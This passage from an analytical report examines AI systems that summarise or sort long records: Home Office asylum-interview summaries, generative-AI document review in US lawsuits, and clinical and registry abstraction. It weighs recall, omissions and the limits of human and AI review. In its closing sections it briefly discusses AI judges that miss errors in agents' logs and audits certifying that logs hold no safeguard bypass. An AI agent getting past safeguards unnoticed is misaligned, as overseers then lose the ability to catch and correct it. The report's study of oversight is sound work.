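Technical specialists had checked every summary before the officials received it. They removed the 9% that were inaccurate or lacked information, and officials handled those cases in the usual way. Even after this screening, 23% of users said they were not fully confident in the summaries. That figure evidently comes from a survey with 26 responses, so it represents about six people. In the campaign briefing *AI in Asylum Decisions*, Alsherif and Deen (2026) give it as 23% of caseworkers, which makes it sound much firmer than it is.

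The summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers had left out references to keep the pilot technically simple, and some officials said they saved little time because the references were missing. References would help an official check a doubtful statement, but would not help them notice that the summary had left something out.

### What screening does to a pilot

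The Home Office reported that the tool did not appear to affect the quality of decisions. Reviewers checked a sample of decisions from both groups and upheld a similar share in each. But the officials with the tool never received the summaries that the specialists had rejected. The pilot therefore tested only screened summaries, and its result cannot be applied to a service that sends every summary straight to the official.

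An invented example makes the gap clearer. Suppose that the tool produces 1,000 summaries, that 9% are faulty as in the pilot, and that a fifth of the faulty ones lead an official to a flawed decision that they would not otherwise have made. Then

extra flawed decisions = summaries × share faulty × share of faulty ones that mislead = 1,000 × 0.09 × 0.20 = 18

In the pilot, the specialists removed the 90 faulty summaries, so those 18 decisions could not occur. Removing the summaries would have prevented such decisions even if every faulty summary misled its reader. The pilot therefore provides almost no information about the share that mislead, which the Home Office would need to know before dropping the screening.

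The pilot was also too small to detect harm on this scale. Even if reviewers had checked all 429 logged cases, and they normally uphold 90% of decisions, chance alone could shift the difference between the groups by about 7 percentage points in either direction. The 18 extra flawed decisions amount to 1.8 points. The reviewers checked only a sample, so the uncertainty is larger.

Screening may also have distorted the comparison. Long or confused interviews are probably harder to summarise. If so, the specialists disproportionately removed difficult cases from the group with the tool, while the other group kept all of its cases. This would make the tool look better for both decision quality and speed.

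The 23 minutes also don't include the time specialists spent screening summaries. A specialist has to go through the transcript to notice that a summary lacks an important fact, and that took officials more than an hour without the tool. A service that kept the pilot's screening might therefore save no time overall. The Home Office acknowledged that small pilots give only an indication of what a full rollout would look like, and recommended close monitoring and a full evaluation afterwards.

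### In use since April 2026

The tool became operational on 27 April 2026, according to an answer given the next day by Alex Norris, then the minister responsible for asylum. The Home Office had planned to introduce it in January. On 20 April, Norris had told Parliament that two AI tools were in use in asylum casework, but added in the same answer that this tool had "not yet been rolled out operationally" (Norris (2026), in *Asylum*).

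Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, also dates the rollout to April in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026) and says that it covered all asylum caseworkers. The group identifies the model as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. In October 2026 the Home Office was still defending the tool as an aid for staff.

Specialists now check only a small sample of the summaries. In *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, Illingworth (2026) reviews the results the Home Office has disclosed. Of 203 summaries checked after the rollout, 139 passed and 45 failed (22%). Failed or doubtful summaries go to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed. Counting only those 30 as failures gives a rate of 15% of the 203 checked.

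Both rates are higher than the pilot's 9%, and Open Rights Group presents them as evidence that the tool does worse in live use. But the pilot and live checks used different criteria. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. Under the current rules, a summary fails if the reviewer finds it useless for getting an overview of the case or scores it 2 or less for factual consistency. Reviewers also score whether it leaves out the most important facts, but Illingworth points out that a low score here cannot make a summary fail. A summary could omit the threat that made the applicant flee and still pass. The live failure rate may therefore understate omissions, which are the most important problem.

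The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, a report by the immigration law news service EIN, cites an estimate of 70,000 cases between April and July. If every case involved a summary, specialists checked about 0.3% of them, and if many did not, the share is higher. Officials can also report errors to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. As with the sparse user feedback on ChatEHR, the small number of reports is weak evidence of accuracy.

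### The legal dispute

Three barristers set out the legal case against the tool in Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (March 2026). They also examine a second tool, which searches information about applicants' home countries. They first argue that both tools write new text and may leave out crucial facts, but the law requires officials to consider every fact that matters to the claim. An official who relied on a summary and missed such a fact could make an unlawful decision.

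The barristers also argue that the Home Office has a duty to find out how accurate the tools are and how they affect decisions. They say a proper test of quality would measure whether the tools correctly identified the relevant facts or disregarded them. The pilot's check on finished decisions did not measure this directly.

Norris replied to Parliament that nobody can use the tool to decide a claim and that officials must read all the evidence before deciding. Regular quality checks assess whether they have considered every document. The barristers had found no clear guidance requiring officials to read all the source material, and no technical measures to ensure that they do. Much of the legal argument depends on whether officials read this material, since a poor summary does less damage if the official also reads the full transcript carefully.

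Illingworth sees a conflict between the government's two main claims. The 23 minutes were saved on reviewing the transcript, so Illingworth thinks the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. That may be right, but the pilot does not prove it. Officials described the summary as a refresher, and someone who already knows the outline of a case may read the same pages faster. Records of which pages officials opened, and for how long, would help settle the question.

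Applicants could catch some of the errors themselves, because they know better than anyone which facts should be in the summary. They may correct the record of their interview, but they do not receive the summary. Anna Turley, who succeeded Norris, confirmed in August 2026 that applicants "are not specifically told" about the use of AI. The barristers consider this likely to be unlawful and argue that fairness entitles applicants to see the summary. Their opinion is not a court ruling. A campaigning organisation commissioned it, and the barristers had to rely on public information.

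Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools and commission an independent audit. It also disputes that they have made the system faster. According to its analysis, the monthly number of first decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average wait between interview and decision was 29% longer. Staffing and policy changes also affect these figures, so they don't show that the tools slowed decisions, but they don't support the promised gain either.

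The Home Office says it monitors the tools and will publish updated evaluations. The tools may also face an outside inspection. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) reports that the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration has asked Open Rights Group for more information while planning next year's inspections. The inspectorate would not confirm which subjects it is considering, but noted that in 2025 it had found the effectiveness and reliability of one of the tools to be "varied".

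## Document review in lawsuits and the estimate of what was missed

American lawyers, like the Home Office with its asylum summaries, often check only a sample of what a system has processed. They have long used such samples to estimate how much a review missed.

During discovery in an American civil lawsuit, each side can require the other to search its own records and hand over what is relevant. The search has to be proportionate to the case, so it need not be perfect. The side that holds the records decides which are relevant, and its opponent sees only what it receives.

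Lawyers used to read every page. In 2012, federal magistrate judge Andrew Peck became the first judge to approve technology-assisted review, as Peck (2026) recounts in *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*. In this method, software learns from documents that lawyers have marked and predicts which others are relevant. With generative AI, lawyers describe in a prompt what counts as relevant, and a language model checks each document against that description without needing marked examples.

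### The elusion rate

The elusion rate is the share of documents set aside as irrelevant that are actually relevant. Lawyers estimate it by reading a random sample of the set-aside documents.

Suppose a tool goes through 100,000 documents. It selects 10,000, of which 8,500 are relevant, and sets aside the other 90,000. Lawyers read 1,000 of the set-aside documents and find 5 relevant ones. Then

elusion rate = 5 / 1,000 = 0.5%

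missed documents = 0.5% × 90,000 = 450

recall = 8,500 / (8,500 + 450) = 95%

Five is a small number, and another sample of 1,000 could easily have contained three or eight. The 95% interval for the elusion rate runs from about 0.16% to 1.16%. The tool may therefore have missed from about 150 to 1,050 documents, and its recall may be from 89% to 98%.

The tool may have missed relevant documents even if a sample contains none. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues explain the usual rule of thumb in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy's *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (2026). If a sample of n documents contains no relevant ones, the upper limit for the elusion rate is about 3/n. Here that would be 0.3%, or 270 missed documents.

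Recall can also be low when the elusion rate is low. If the tool had found only 450 relevant documents instead of 8,500, the 450 it missed would be half of all the relevant documents. In a collection where 1% of the documents are relevant, a tool that set aside every document as irrelevant would have an elusion rate of 1% and a recall of zero.

### Where else a relevant document can get lost

In the most common form of technology-assisted review, people read the documents the software ranks highest, and the software learns from each decision. The review stops when few relevant documents are turning up. Lawyers then often sample only the documents that nobody has read, so the sample can't include relevant documents that a reviewer read and wrongly rejected.

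*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article by the consultant Douglas Forrest for ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, works through an invented example with five million documents.

| Group | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers marked as relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Reviewers marked as irrelevant | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
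| Nobody read | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

With only the last sample, a lawyer would accept the reviewers' 250,000 documents as relevant, add 80,000 missed ones and get a recall of 76%. All three samples together give 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%. The example assumes that reviewers wrongly rejected 300,000 documents, 40% of those they marked as irrelevant, which seems extreme. But Forrest also cites a 2024 study of a real review, by O'Halloran, Grossman and colleagues, in which the elusion method overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points in several comparisons. In one comparison, it gave 91% and the fuller method gave 55%.

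This objection has less force when a language model judges every document, because no human reviewer has rejected anything beforehand. Documents can still disappear at an earlier stage, however. Lawyers often run a keyword search first and give the tool only the results. The overall recall is then a product:

overall recall = recall of the search × recall of the tool

If the 100,000 documents in the first example came from a search that had found 80% of the relevant ones, overall recall would be 76% instead of 95%. An elusion sample from the 90,000 set-aside documents would not reveal the difference.

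Some courts have responded by requiring wider samples. In lawsuits over sexual assaults by Uber drivers and over insulin prices, the judges rejected plans that relied on elusion alone. The judge in the insulin case was concerned about "opaque and potentially unreliable recall calculations". Forrest has advised plaintiffs in both disputes, which creates an interest in stricter checks but doesn't affect the arithmetic.

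Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for the review-software company Relativity, also recommend sampling from the whole reviewed collection. Lawyers mark the sample without knowing how the system classified each document, which gives a direct estimate of recall. Hiding the classification matters because people who know that the system has rejected a set of documents may expect to find nothing relevant in it. If relevant documents are rare, though, the lawyers have to read many irrelevant ones to find enough relevant ones for a precise estimate.

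### A test on 1,600 documents

In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, Keeling, Mangum and colleagues tested aiR for Review, Relativity's generative AI tool, on 1,600 documents from a company's response to a regulator's subpoena. The tool used GPT-4o from May 2024, which newer models have long replaced. An advance excerpt reported 89% recall and 85% precision, while the final version in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy reports 83.9% recall and 84.7% precision. Both recall figures exceed the 70% to 75% that lawyers commonly accept.

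The tool sorts documents into more than two piles, and the final version reports how many relevant documents ended up in each.

| Tool's verdict | Documents | Relevant, according to the lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 554 | 469 |
| Borderline | 368 | 69 |
| Not relevant | 600 | 10 |
| Junk | 62 | 2 |
| Error | 16 | 9 |

Only 10 of the 90 missed documents were in the "not relevant" pile. A lawyer who checked just that pile would have found an elusion rate of 1.7% and estimated recall at 98%. Treating the borderline documents as relevant too raises recall to 96.2% but lowers precision to 58.4%. So a vendor's elusion rate means little unless the lawyers know which piles it covers and what happens to the borderline documents.

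The recall figure also leaves out about 6% of the original collection, which the researchers removed before drawing the sample because the tool couldn't process it. Some of these documents had no readable text, and others had too much (more than 150 kilobytes, or roughly 25,000 words).

### Generative AI against a team of 24

A second study followed in June 2026. *Results Are In*, Keeling's summary on Relativity's website, describes how the law firm Redgrave ran two reviews of about 45,000 documents from a public archive. A lawyer did one review with aiR for Review, and a team of 24 did the other with Relativity's older software, which learns from reviewers' decisions. The documents concerned opioid marketing and counted as relevant only if they contained evidence about whether the company had complied with federal rules. An expert on the subject, who had not seen the results of either review,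 marked a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant.

| | Generative AI | Older software and 24 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88% | 64% |
| Elusion rate | 1% | 3% |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |
| Working time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

The recall figures are rough because the sample had only 73 relevant documents. Their 95% intervals run from about 78% to 93% for generative AI and about 53% to 74% for the team. Even so, the gap is too large to be due to chance.

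The AI probably saved less time than it appears. At these rates, generative AI selected about 10,000 documents and the team about 5,400. Nobody can read 10,000 documents in 18 hours, so the 18 hours evidently exclude any further human review of the selection.

The team's quality check is a real example of the problem Forrest describes. The team sampled the documents the older software had set aside, found nothing relevant and reported 100% recall. The documents that would have lowered that figure were among those reviewers had read and rejected. Redgrave attributes the 64% to this team and its set-up, so it is not a general score for the older software.

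### When the expert changed his mind

Both recall figures depend on the expert's marking being correct. Redgrave tested part of it by rechecking 151 documents that he had marked as irrelevant but generative AI had selected. This time he saw the tool's reasons and the passages it cited. He changed 10 to relevant and, according to Cameron in *Gen AI TAR*, another 6 to borderline. He kept his original decision on the remaining 135.

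If the 10 changes were corrections, the sample contained at least 83 relevant documents and the expert had missed 12% of them the first time. Keeling presents the changes as a benefit of the tool because it drew the expert's attention to documents that deserved another look. Cameron objects that no second expert checked whether the tool's reasons were right. A well-written explanation with citations can persuade a reader even if it is wrong.

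The re-check was also limited to documents that the expert had rejected and the tool had marked as relevant. He did not reconsider the documents that he had marked as relevant and the tool had rejected, although he might have changed his mind about some of those too. He also did not re-check the roughly 775 documents that both had rejected. The 10 changes could therefore only improve the tool's results.

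If all 10 changes are right, a rough calculation puts the tool's recall at about 89% and the team's between 57% and 69%, depending on how many of the 10 the team had found. But if the expert also wrongly rejected 2% of the documents that the tool had rejected, the tool missed about 15 more relevant documents, and its recall drops to about 75%. The tool would probably still have higher recall than the team, but its exact recall is much less certain than the figure of 88% suggests.

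In the earlier study, two lawyers who had led the original review divided the 1,600 documents between them. No document was marked independently by both, so the study doesn't measure how often they would have disagreed. In trial rounds with 100 other documents, the tool's result differed from the original reviewers' marking 16 times, and the lawyers agreed with the tool's result in 9 of those cases. Human marking is an uncertain standard for judging the tool, much as clinicians' notes were for AI scribes. A tester can measure the uncertainty by having a second expert mark the same documents independently.

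### The LinkedIn ruling

The question of whether the other side in a lawsuit may see an elusion estimate came up in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, in which subscribers accuse the company of monopolising professional social networking. LinkedIn ran 25 search strings over the files of 19 people, which left 204,444 documents. It used aiR for Review to make the final decisions on relevance, and people checked samples from each of the tool's categories.

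The subscribers asked the court to prohibit the keyword search, require LinkedIn to run the tool on all the files, and order the company to disclose its elusion estimates, its error rate and the number of people checking the tool. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied all three requests in an order filed on 1 July 2026.

eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes her two reasons for not ordering disclosure of the estimates. First, an earlier order in the case required a party only to announce that it would use technology-assisted review. Beeler treated aiR for Review as a form of such review, and LinkedIn had announced it and answered further questions. Second, American courts rarely let one side investigate how the other conducted its search, which lawyers call "discovery on discovery". The side that asks has to point to a specific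 deficiency in what it received. The subscribers had pointed only to the number of documents under review.

Beeler applied similar reasoning to the keyword search. The subscribers had not shown that any of the 25 strings was too narrow, and without the search LinkedIn would have had to process several terabytes of data. She ordered the two sides to discuss the strings and let the subscribers return to court if they could not agree.

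Peck calls this the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final decisions on relevance. That reading is generous because the subscribers never objected to this use of the tool. Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026), in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, note that the court did not say it was approving the use of AI. The order also doesn't bind other courts.

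The main difficulty with the ruling is that one side holds most of the evidence. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* points out that only the party holding the documents can measure elusion, while its opponent has to identify a gap before it can see the result. The opponent can sometimes find a gap without the estimate, for example when an email mentions an attachment it never received, or when a third party hands over a message that the company did not. But this works only for missing documents that leave a trace elsewhere.

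A second criticism, made in ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026), is that the court applied a rule the parties had written for earlier technology, even though LinkedIn's tool decided on relevance by itself and without any training examples. In *James v. Cerebras Systems*, a case in the same district, the parties agreed on separate rules for generative AI. They promised to share their prompts and elusion rates, and to let each other sample documents that the keyword search had excluded.

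Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) defends the ruling by arguing that lawyers define the task, apply the software and check the results the same way whichever technology makes the predictions. That is a good reason to hold the technologies to the same standard, but it doesn't show whether the standard is strict enough. Davies, Wenzel and Guruli argue in *Discovery Ruling Shows How Extant Rules Mesh With AI Tools* (2026) that outsiders don't need to audit a well-designed review because it has quality control built in. The opioid study weakens this argument, since a standard built-in check reported 100% when the real figure was about 64%. LinkedIn's samples covered every category and may have been more informative, but the subscribers can't tell without the results.

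The estimates would not have resolved all of the subscribers' concerns. The subscribers feared that the keyword search had removed relevant documents, and an elusion rate for the 204,444 documents that passed the search can't show whether it had.

Other judges may decide differently. One day after the LinkedIn order was filed, a court in the same district ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of training documents that its reviewers had marked as irrelevant, according to *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission had objected to the scope of Uber's production. The LinkedIn ruling also doesn't free companies from checking their own reviews. A lawyer still has to certify that the search was reasonable, and Peck advises companies to keep measuring elusion and recall even if they don't have to disclose them.

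### What counting documents leaves out

Recall and elusion count every document equally, just as recall counts every fact in a patient's chart equally. The 450 missed documents in the first example could all be copies of a meeting invitation, or one of them could be the email that decides the case. In *BCBSM v. Walgreen*, a 2023 case that Ahmadia and colleagues cite, the court's procedure therefore also called for an estimate of how important the missed documents were.

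Both measures also depend on judging each document alone. Suppose one file contains a memo that lists three options for dealing with a faulty valve, ending with "C: leave it out of the report." Another file contains a director's email that says only "Let's go with C." The email doesn't look relevant without the memo, so the tool sets it aside. A lawyer who reviews the email in the elusion sample, also without the memo, marks it as irrelevant too. The tool's decision therefore counts as correct, although the two documents together show who chose to conceal the fault.

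Keeling and colleagues encountered simpler versions of this problem. The company's working papers had cover pages that explained what they were, but the software stored each cover page as a separate document. Human reviewers could read the two together, which the tool could not do. After trying the tool on a small sample, the researchers judged it ineffective for sorting these papers by topic. In another test, the tool had to find documents on a topic limited to 2023. It had no access to the documents' dates, and only 17 of the 93 it selected were correct.

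An organisation can fix both of these faults by attaching the cover page and the date to the text. Linking the memo and the email is harder, because someone first has to notice that they belong together. William Hamilton argues in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy that emails and drafts get their meaning only in relation to one another, and that reading them separately loses it.

The studies therefore provide evidence only about sorting documents, which is just part of what lawyers now use AI for. Cameron points out that every result in the opioid study is a yes-or-no label, while the same software can also write summaries and chronologies. A chronology can cite only relevant documents and still put two events in the wrong order or leave out the one that connects them, and these are errors that recall and elusion don't measure.

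## What the cases share, and what this means for oversight that needs the whole record

Most of the faulty outputs in the earlier cases gave no sign of error, and only the veterans' contracts came with a warning that any reader could have noticed. The table compares the cases by record. Its third column uses the four points where a fact can be lost, taken from the invented penicillin chart: a system may never read the fact, read it but not find it, find it but weigh it wrongly, or find it but not report it.

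| Record | Main failure | Where the fact was lost | Sign in the output | What helped | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient histories | Missing old or scattered entries | Never read, or read but not found | Usually none | Searching for passages; the full record for changes over time | Moderate: controlled tests, mostly of small models |
| NHS medication reviews | Applying sound rules badly to the patient | Wrongly weighed | None | No remedy tested | Moderate: real patients, but one model and one clinician |
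| Clinical notes | Omitting facts, which AI judges then overlook | Not reported | None | Listing the facts and checking each one | Good on the judges' weakness, moderate on the remedy |
| Contracts | Missing conflicts between distant clauses | Read but not found | None | Pairing related clauses and rereading them in context | Moderate: mostly planted conflicts |
| Treasury accounts | Using superseded figures | Later volume never read, or wrongly weighed | None: the cited figure is real | Better text extraction; dates on each passage | Good that it happens, weak on how often |
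| Server logs | Taking the first anomaly for the cause | Never read, or wrongly weighed | Only in the log of the agent's steps | Extracting the evidence first; rules for that system | Good: several studies, but largely one benchmark |
| AI agents' logs | Missing the step where the error began | Read but not found, or never shown to the judge | Often none in the final reply | Checking every step | Good for planted errors, weak for natural ones |
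| Veterans' contracts | Judging a contract by its first pages | Never read | Sometimes: fields marked "not found" | No remedy tested | Good on the script, weak on its effect |
| Asylum interviews | Possible omissions from summaries | Not reported | None | Specialists screening every summary | Weak: no published omission rate |
| Lawsuit documents | Setting relevant documents aside | Removed by a keyword search, or wrongly rejected | None without a sample | Sampling every pile | Good on the arithmetic, moderate on the tools |

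Some failures recur in very different records. The Treasury agents used figures that a later volume had replaced, and AI scribes can make a similar mistake within a single conversation. Fox and colleagues found that, in one consultation, two commercial scribes recorded a treatment as given even though the clinician had explicitly retracted it.

### Failures of the system and failures of the model

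The cases differ in whether a perfect reader with the same input would have given the right answer. When it would not have, the system's design is at fault. No reader could learn what page 60 of a contract says from its first 10,000 characters. Nor could one learn a patient's earlier history from a chart cut to its last two years, or an agent's earlier steps from its final reply, which is all that some judges receive.

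In other cases, such as the scribes' notes and the long contracts, the model had the information it needed and still failed. The Treasury accounts and the server logs involve both kinds of failure, so better search would have solved only part of the problem there.

An organisation can find many design failures without knowing the right answers, by comparing the record with what went into the model. These failures affect every record of a certain kind, and a stronger model doesn't fix them. Model failures vary from record to record, and a tester can recognise them only by knowing the correct answer. The distinction is less clear with agents because the model decides what to open, so an agent may never open the later volume of accounts even though no fixed limit prevents it.

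### What a clean result has to establish

Audits, safety reviews and eligibility checks often end in a claim about an entire record, such as that nothing in a patient's chart rules out a drug, or that an agent's logs contain no attempt to bypass a safeguard. The argument against relying on an AI reader for such claims has three steps.

1. As with the question about amoxicillin, a single entry anywhere in the record can make the statement false, and only a search that found no such entry supports it.
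2. AI readers miss some relevant entries, usually without any sign of it.
3. The more facts a judgement requires, the more likely it is that the reader has missed at least one.

If a reader finds each of n relevant facts with probability p, and the misses are independent, then

probability of finding all the facts = pⁿ

If a reader has a 95% chance of finding each fact, independently of the others, it finds all of 10 facts about 60% of the time and all of 20 about 36% of the time.

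Incomplete evidence doesn't always lead to a wrong conclusion. If one entry is enough to rule out a drug, a reader with p = 0.95 overlooks it in 5% of the charts that contain it, however many other facts are relevant. If the danger appears only when three entries are read together, such as a prescription, a dose and a kidney test, the reader finds all three in 86% of charts and misses the danger in the rest. The 60% is the share of reviews that use all the relevant facts. The share that reach the right conclusion may be much higher.

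*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides real data on the gap between average and complete coverage. CARE is a system that highlights sentences in the source that a medical summary has probably left out. It highlighted 89% to 92% of the omissions in five collections of documents, but missed at least one omission in 56% to 94% of the long documents. To reach this coverage in the two collections of longer hospital records, it had to highlight 62% to 66% of all sentences, so a doctor would still have to check about two thirds of a record.

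### When misses come in clusters

Misses are rarely independent. If four of the ten facts are in one letter and the system never opens it, it misses all four. For a given average miss rate, this clustering makes complete reviews more common, because the misses fall on fewer records.

Suppose a reader finds 99% of the facts in nine out of ten records, but only 59% in the rest, which are more difficult. The average is 95%. If misses within each record are independent, the reader finds all 10 facts in about 81% of records, and all 20 facts in about 74%. Whatever the pattern of misses, the share of records in which the reader finds all 10 facts must lie between 50% and 95%. It can't exceed the rate for a single fact, and if each of the 10 facts is missed in 5% of records, at most 50% of records can have a miss.

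But clustering makes the remaining failures worse. In this example, the reader misses an average of four of the ten facts in a difficult record and almost never finds them all. The difficult records are probably the long charts of very sick patients, where a wrong statement could do the most harm. An organisation that knows only the 95% average can't tell this reader from one whose misses are spread evenly across records.

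### What a person can see when signing off

Organisations often rely on a person to approve the output. This works for errors that are visible in the output or that the person can find by checking it against something else. A clinician who signs a scribe's note was present at the consultation and may remember an allergy the note left out. A doctor who reads only the summary of someone else's chart has no such memory and can't recover a missing entry from the summary, however carefully they read it.

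*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why reviewers overlook omissions. Chen and colleagues planted errors in answer keys, which list all the acceptable answers to a question, and had language models review them. The models caught wrongly included answers six to seven times more often than missing ones. As with the AI judges of clinical notes, a missing item gives the reviewer nothing to check. To certify that the list is complete, the reviewer has to compile it again. The paper reports the ratio for only one way of setting up the review, but the explanation should apply to people too.

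An experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) seems to contradict this. According to PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they edited before "sending". Four of the drafts contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them: a misspelt drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic emergency treated as a stomach bug. Fox and colleagues note that the physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of the time.

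The physicians had the patient's message in front of them, including the symptoms that suggested a blood clot, so they could notice the omission by comparing the message with the reply. In a full-record review, the equivalent evidence may be in a chart of several hundred notes that the reviewer hasn't opened. The experiment is good evidence that people aren't especially likely to miss omissions when the source is short and visible, although four errors and 20 physicians allow only a rough comparison. It doesn't test omissions from a source that the reviewer cannot see.

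The results are also discouraging for human review in general. Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only one physician caught all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the flawed drafts unedited, and 90% said they trusted the AI.

Having the full source helps reviewers, but they still miss much of what a summary leaves out. Bedi and colleagues had three clinicians, all of whom co-wrote the paper, read medical documents alongside AI summaries and mark important content that was missing. Without assistance, they found 50.4% of the omissions, with individual rates of 70%, 63% and 20%. When CARE's highlights were visible, the clinicians or the highlights identified 79.0%, and the reviews took no longer. But the highlights did not clearly improve the final text. The clinicians' edits reduced omissions by about 12 percentage points with or without them, according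 to an automated check.

### Registry questions that people agree on

A study of a heart registry gives some reason to doubt that AI readers fail mainly on questions without a clear answer. American hospitals answer hundreds of standard questions about each patient for such registries, and trained staff called abstractors take the answers from the chart. In *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026) first used three patients' records at one hospital to work out which documents each question needs. They then tested a large language model on 25 patients at a second hospital, with 232 questions and 4,214 answers.

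Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the more complex questions, and the older Claude Haiku 3.5 answered the simpler ones. Two certified abstractors had independently answered every question before anyone looked at the models' output. They agreed about 98% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion. The models matched the abstractors' final answers 89.6% of the time. The table covers the 157 questions with at least 20 answers each.

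| Type of question | Questions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the patient received a drug or an event occurred | 62 | 96.1% |
| Whether the patient has a condition | 41 | 94.9% |
| Names and other administrative details | 18 | 93.7% |
| Laboratory values and other measurements | 10 | 90.1% |
| Clinical interpretation | 22 | 76.6% |
| Timing of events | 4 | 62.0% |

The models gave the right arrival time for only 5 of the 25 patients. The ambulance handover, the triage note and the nurse's intake record may each give a different time, and the reader has to work out which one counts. Although instructed to decline when unsure, the models declined only 1% of all questions and 4.9% of those about timing.

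The 62% can't be compared directly with the abstractors' 98%, because the 98% is an average over all questions and the researchers did not record agreement by type. Two percent of 4,214 answers is about 84 disagreements, and the four timing questions account for only 100 answers, so the abstractors could have disagreed on most of the timing answers. A fairer comparison combines timing with clinical interpretation, which together have at least 540 answers. Even if every disagreement had fallen there, the abstractors would have agreed on roughly 80% or more, compared with an average accuracy of about 74% for the models. The models probably did worse than people on the hard questions, but by an unknown margin.

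Besides ambiguity, the amount of text the models had to search may also be a cause. They received selected documents for most questions but the whole unfiltered record for three of the four timing questions. Two of the authors work for Carta Healthcare, the company that ran the study, and the other two advise it. Newer models have since replaced both models tested.

These results matter for oversight because eligibility often depends on a date or a judgement, such as whether a patient arrived in time for a treatment. A system that is 90% accurate overall may be much less accurate on the question that decides the case.

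### People don't read whole records either

The main objection to these findings is that they compare AI with an ideal reader, while real reviewers skim, run out of time and sign off anyway. Nobody reads a chart as long as *War and Peace* during an emergency visit, and an imperfect AI reader that finds an old allergy is better than a doctor who never looks for it. VA officials had only hours for one round of contract reviews. People also did worse than AI systems on the Treasury questions, the cancer summaries and the opioid documents.

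In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), clinicians who had an AI system checking their decisions made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The result shows that an AI check can help busy clinicians, but the study did not test whether it can certify a record as free of problems, because the task did not require reading whole records.

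The objection is right about the standard. What matters is how many decisive entries the organisation's present review misses, compared with the same staff using the AI for the same amount of time. If the reviewers act on everything the AI shows them, then

share found with the AI = a + (1 − a) × r

Here a is the share of decisive entries that the AI shows, and r is the share of the remaining ones that the reviewer still finds. If the AI shows 80%, and reviewers who rely on it find only 10% of the rest, together they find 82%. That is much better for an office whose hurried staff used to find 60%, but worse for one whose careful staff used to find 90%.

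The most important quantity is r, which depends on whether people keep reading the source. In Bedi and colleagues' experiment, the highlights covered 56.7% of the omissions and the clinicians found another 22.3%, or about half of those the highlights had missed. That is close to the 50.4% they found without assistance, so they showed no sign of reading less carefully. But they knew they were in a study, and they had the source on the screen. For the asylum summaries, r depends on whether officials still read the transcript, and the Home Office hasn't published any measurement of that.

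A fair comparison should also count the harm from false alarms and from each type of miss. An AI reader that finds more entries on average than people do could still be worse if it misses the rare fatal ones that people usually catch.

### When a second reading helps

A second reader helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each of two readers misses 5% of the facts, and the organisation keeps every fact that either of them finds. If their misses are independent, 0.25% of facts escape both, and the pair has about a 98% chance of finding all of 10 facts. If the second reader also misses half of what the first missed, that chance falls to 78%. If both miss the same facts, it is 60%, the same as for one reader.

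Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

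At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, although some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. Nobody can tell which model to believe on an exam question without knowing the answer, but a model reading a record can cite the page, and a person can check it. An organisation should therefore follow up a fact that only one model found, rather than discard it as a majority vote would. This produces more false alarms, because each model adds its own.

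Agreement between readers is weaker evidence that they are right than it seems. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that when several models consistently make the same error, there is no contradiction to detect.

The second reader should also work without seeing the first reader's conclusion. *VADE* (2026), a paper on building test tasks from professional documents, compared two ways of checking a reference answer. A second worker derived the answer from the evidence without seeing the original analysis, while an inspector received both the evidence and the analysis. The inspector fully identified only 57% of the defects the independent worker had found and missed 32% entirely.

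The comparison favours the independent worker, because it leaves out any defects that only the inspector might have found. The inspector found most cases of missing evidence, so seeing the first analysis doesn't always prevent it from noticing an omission. The inspector did worst when the analysis was consistent but the evidence also supported another reasonable answer, missing 16 of 28 such defects. A reviewer who reads a plausible summary of a chart is in a similar position, and usually has less of the evidence.

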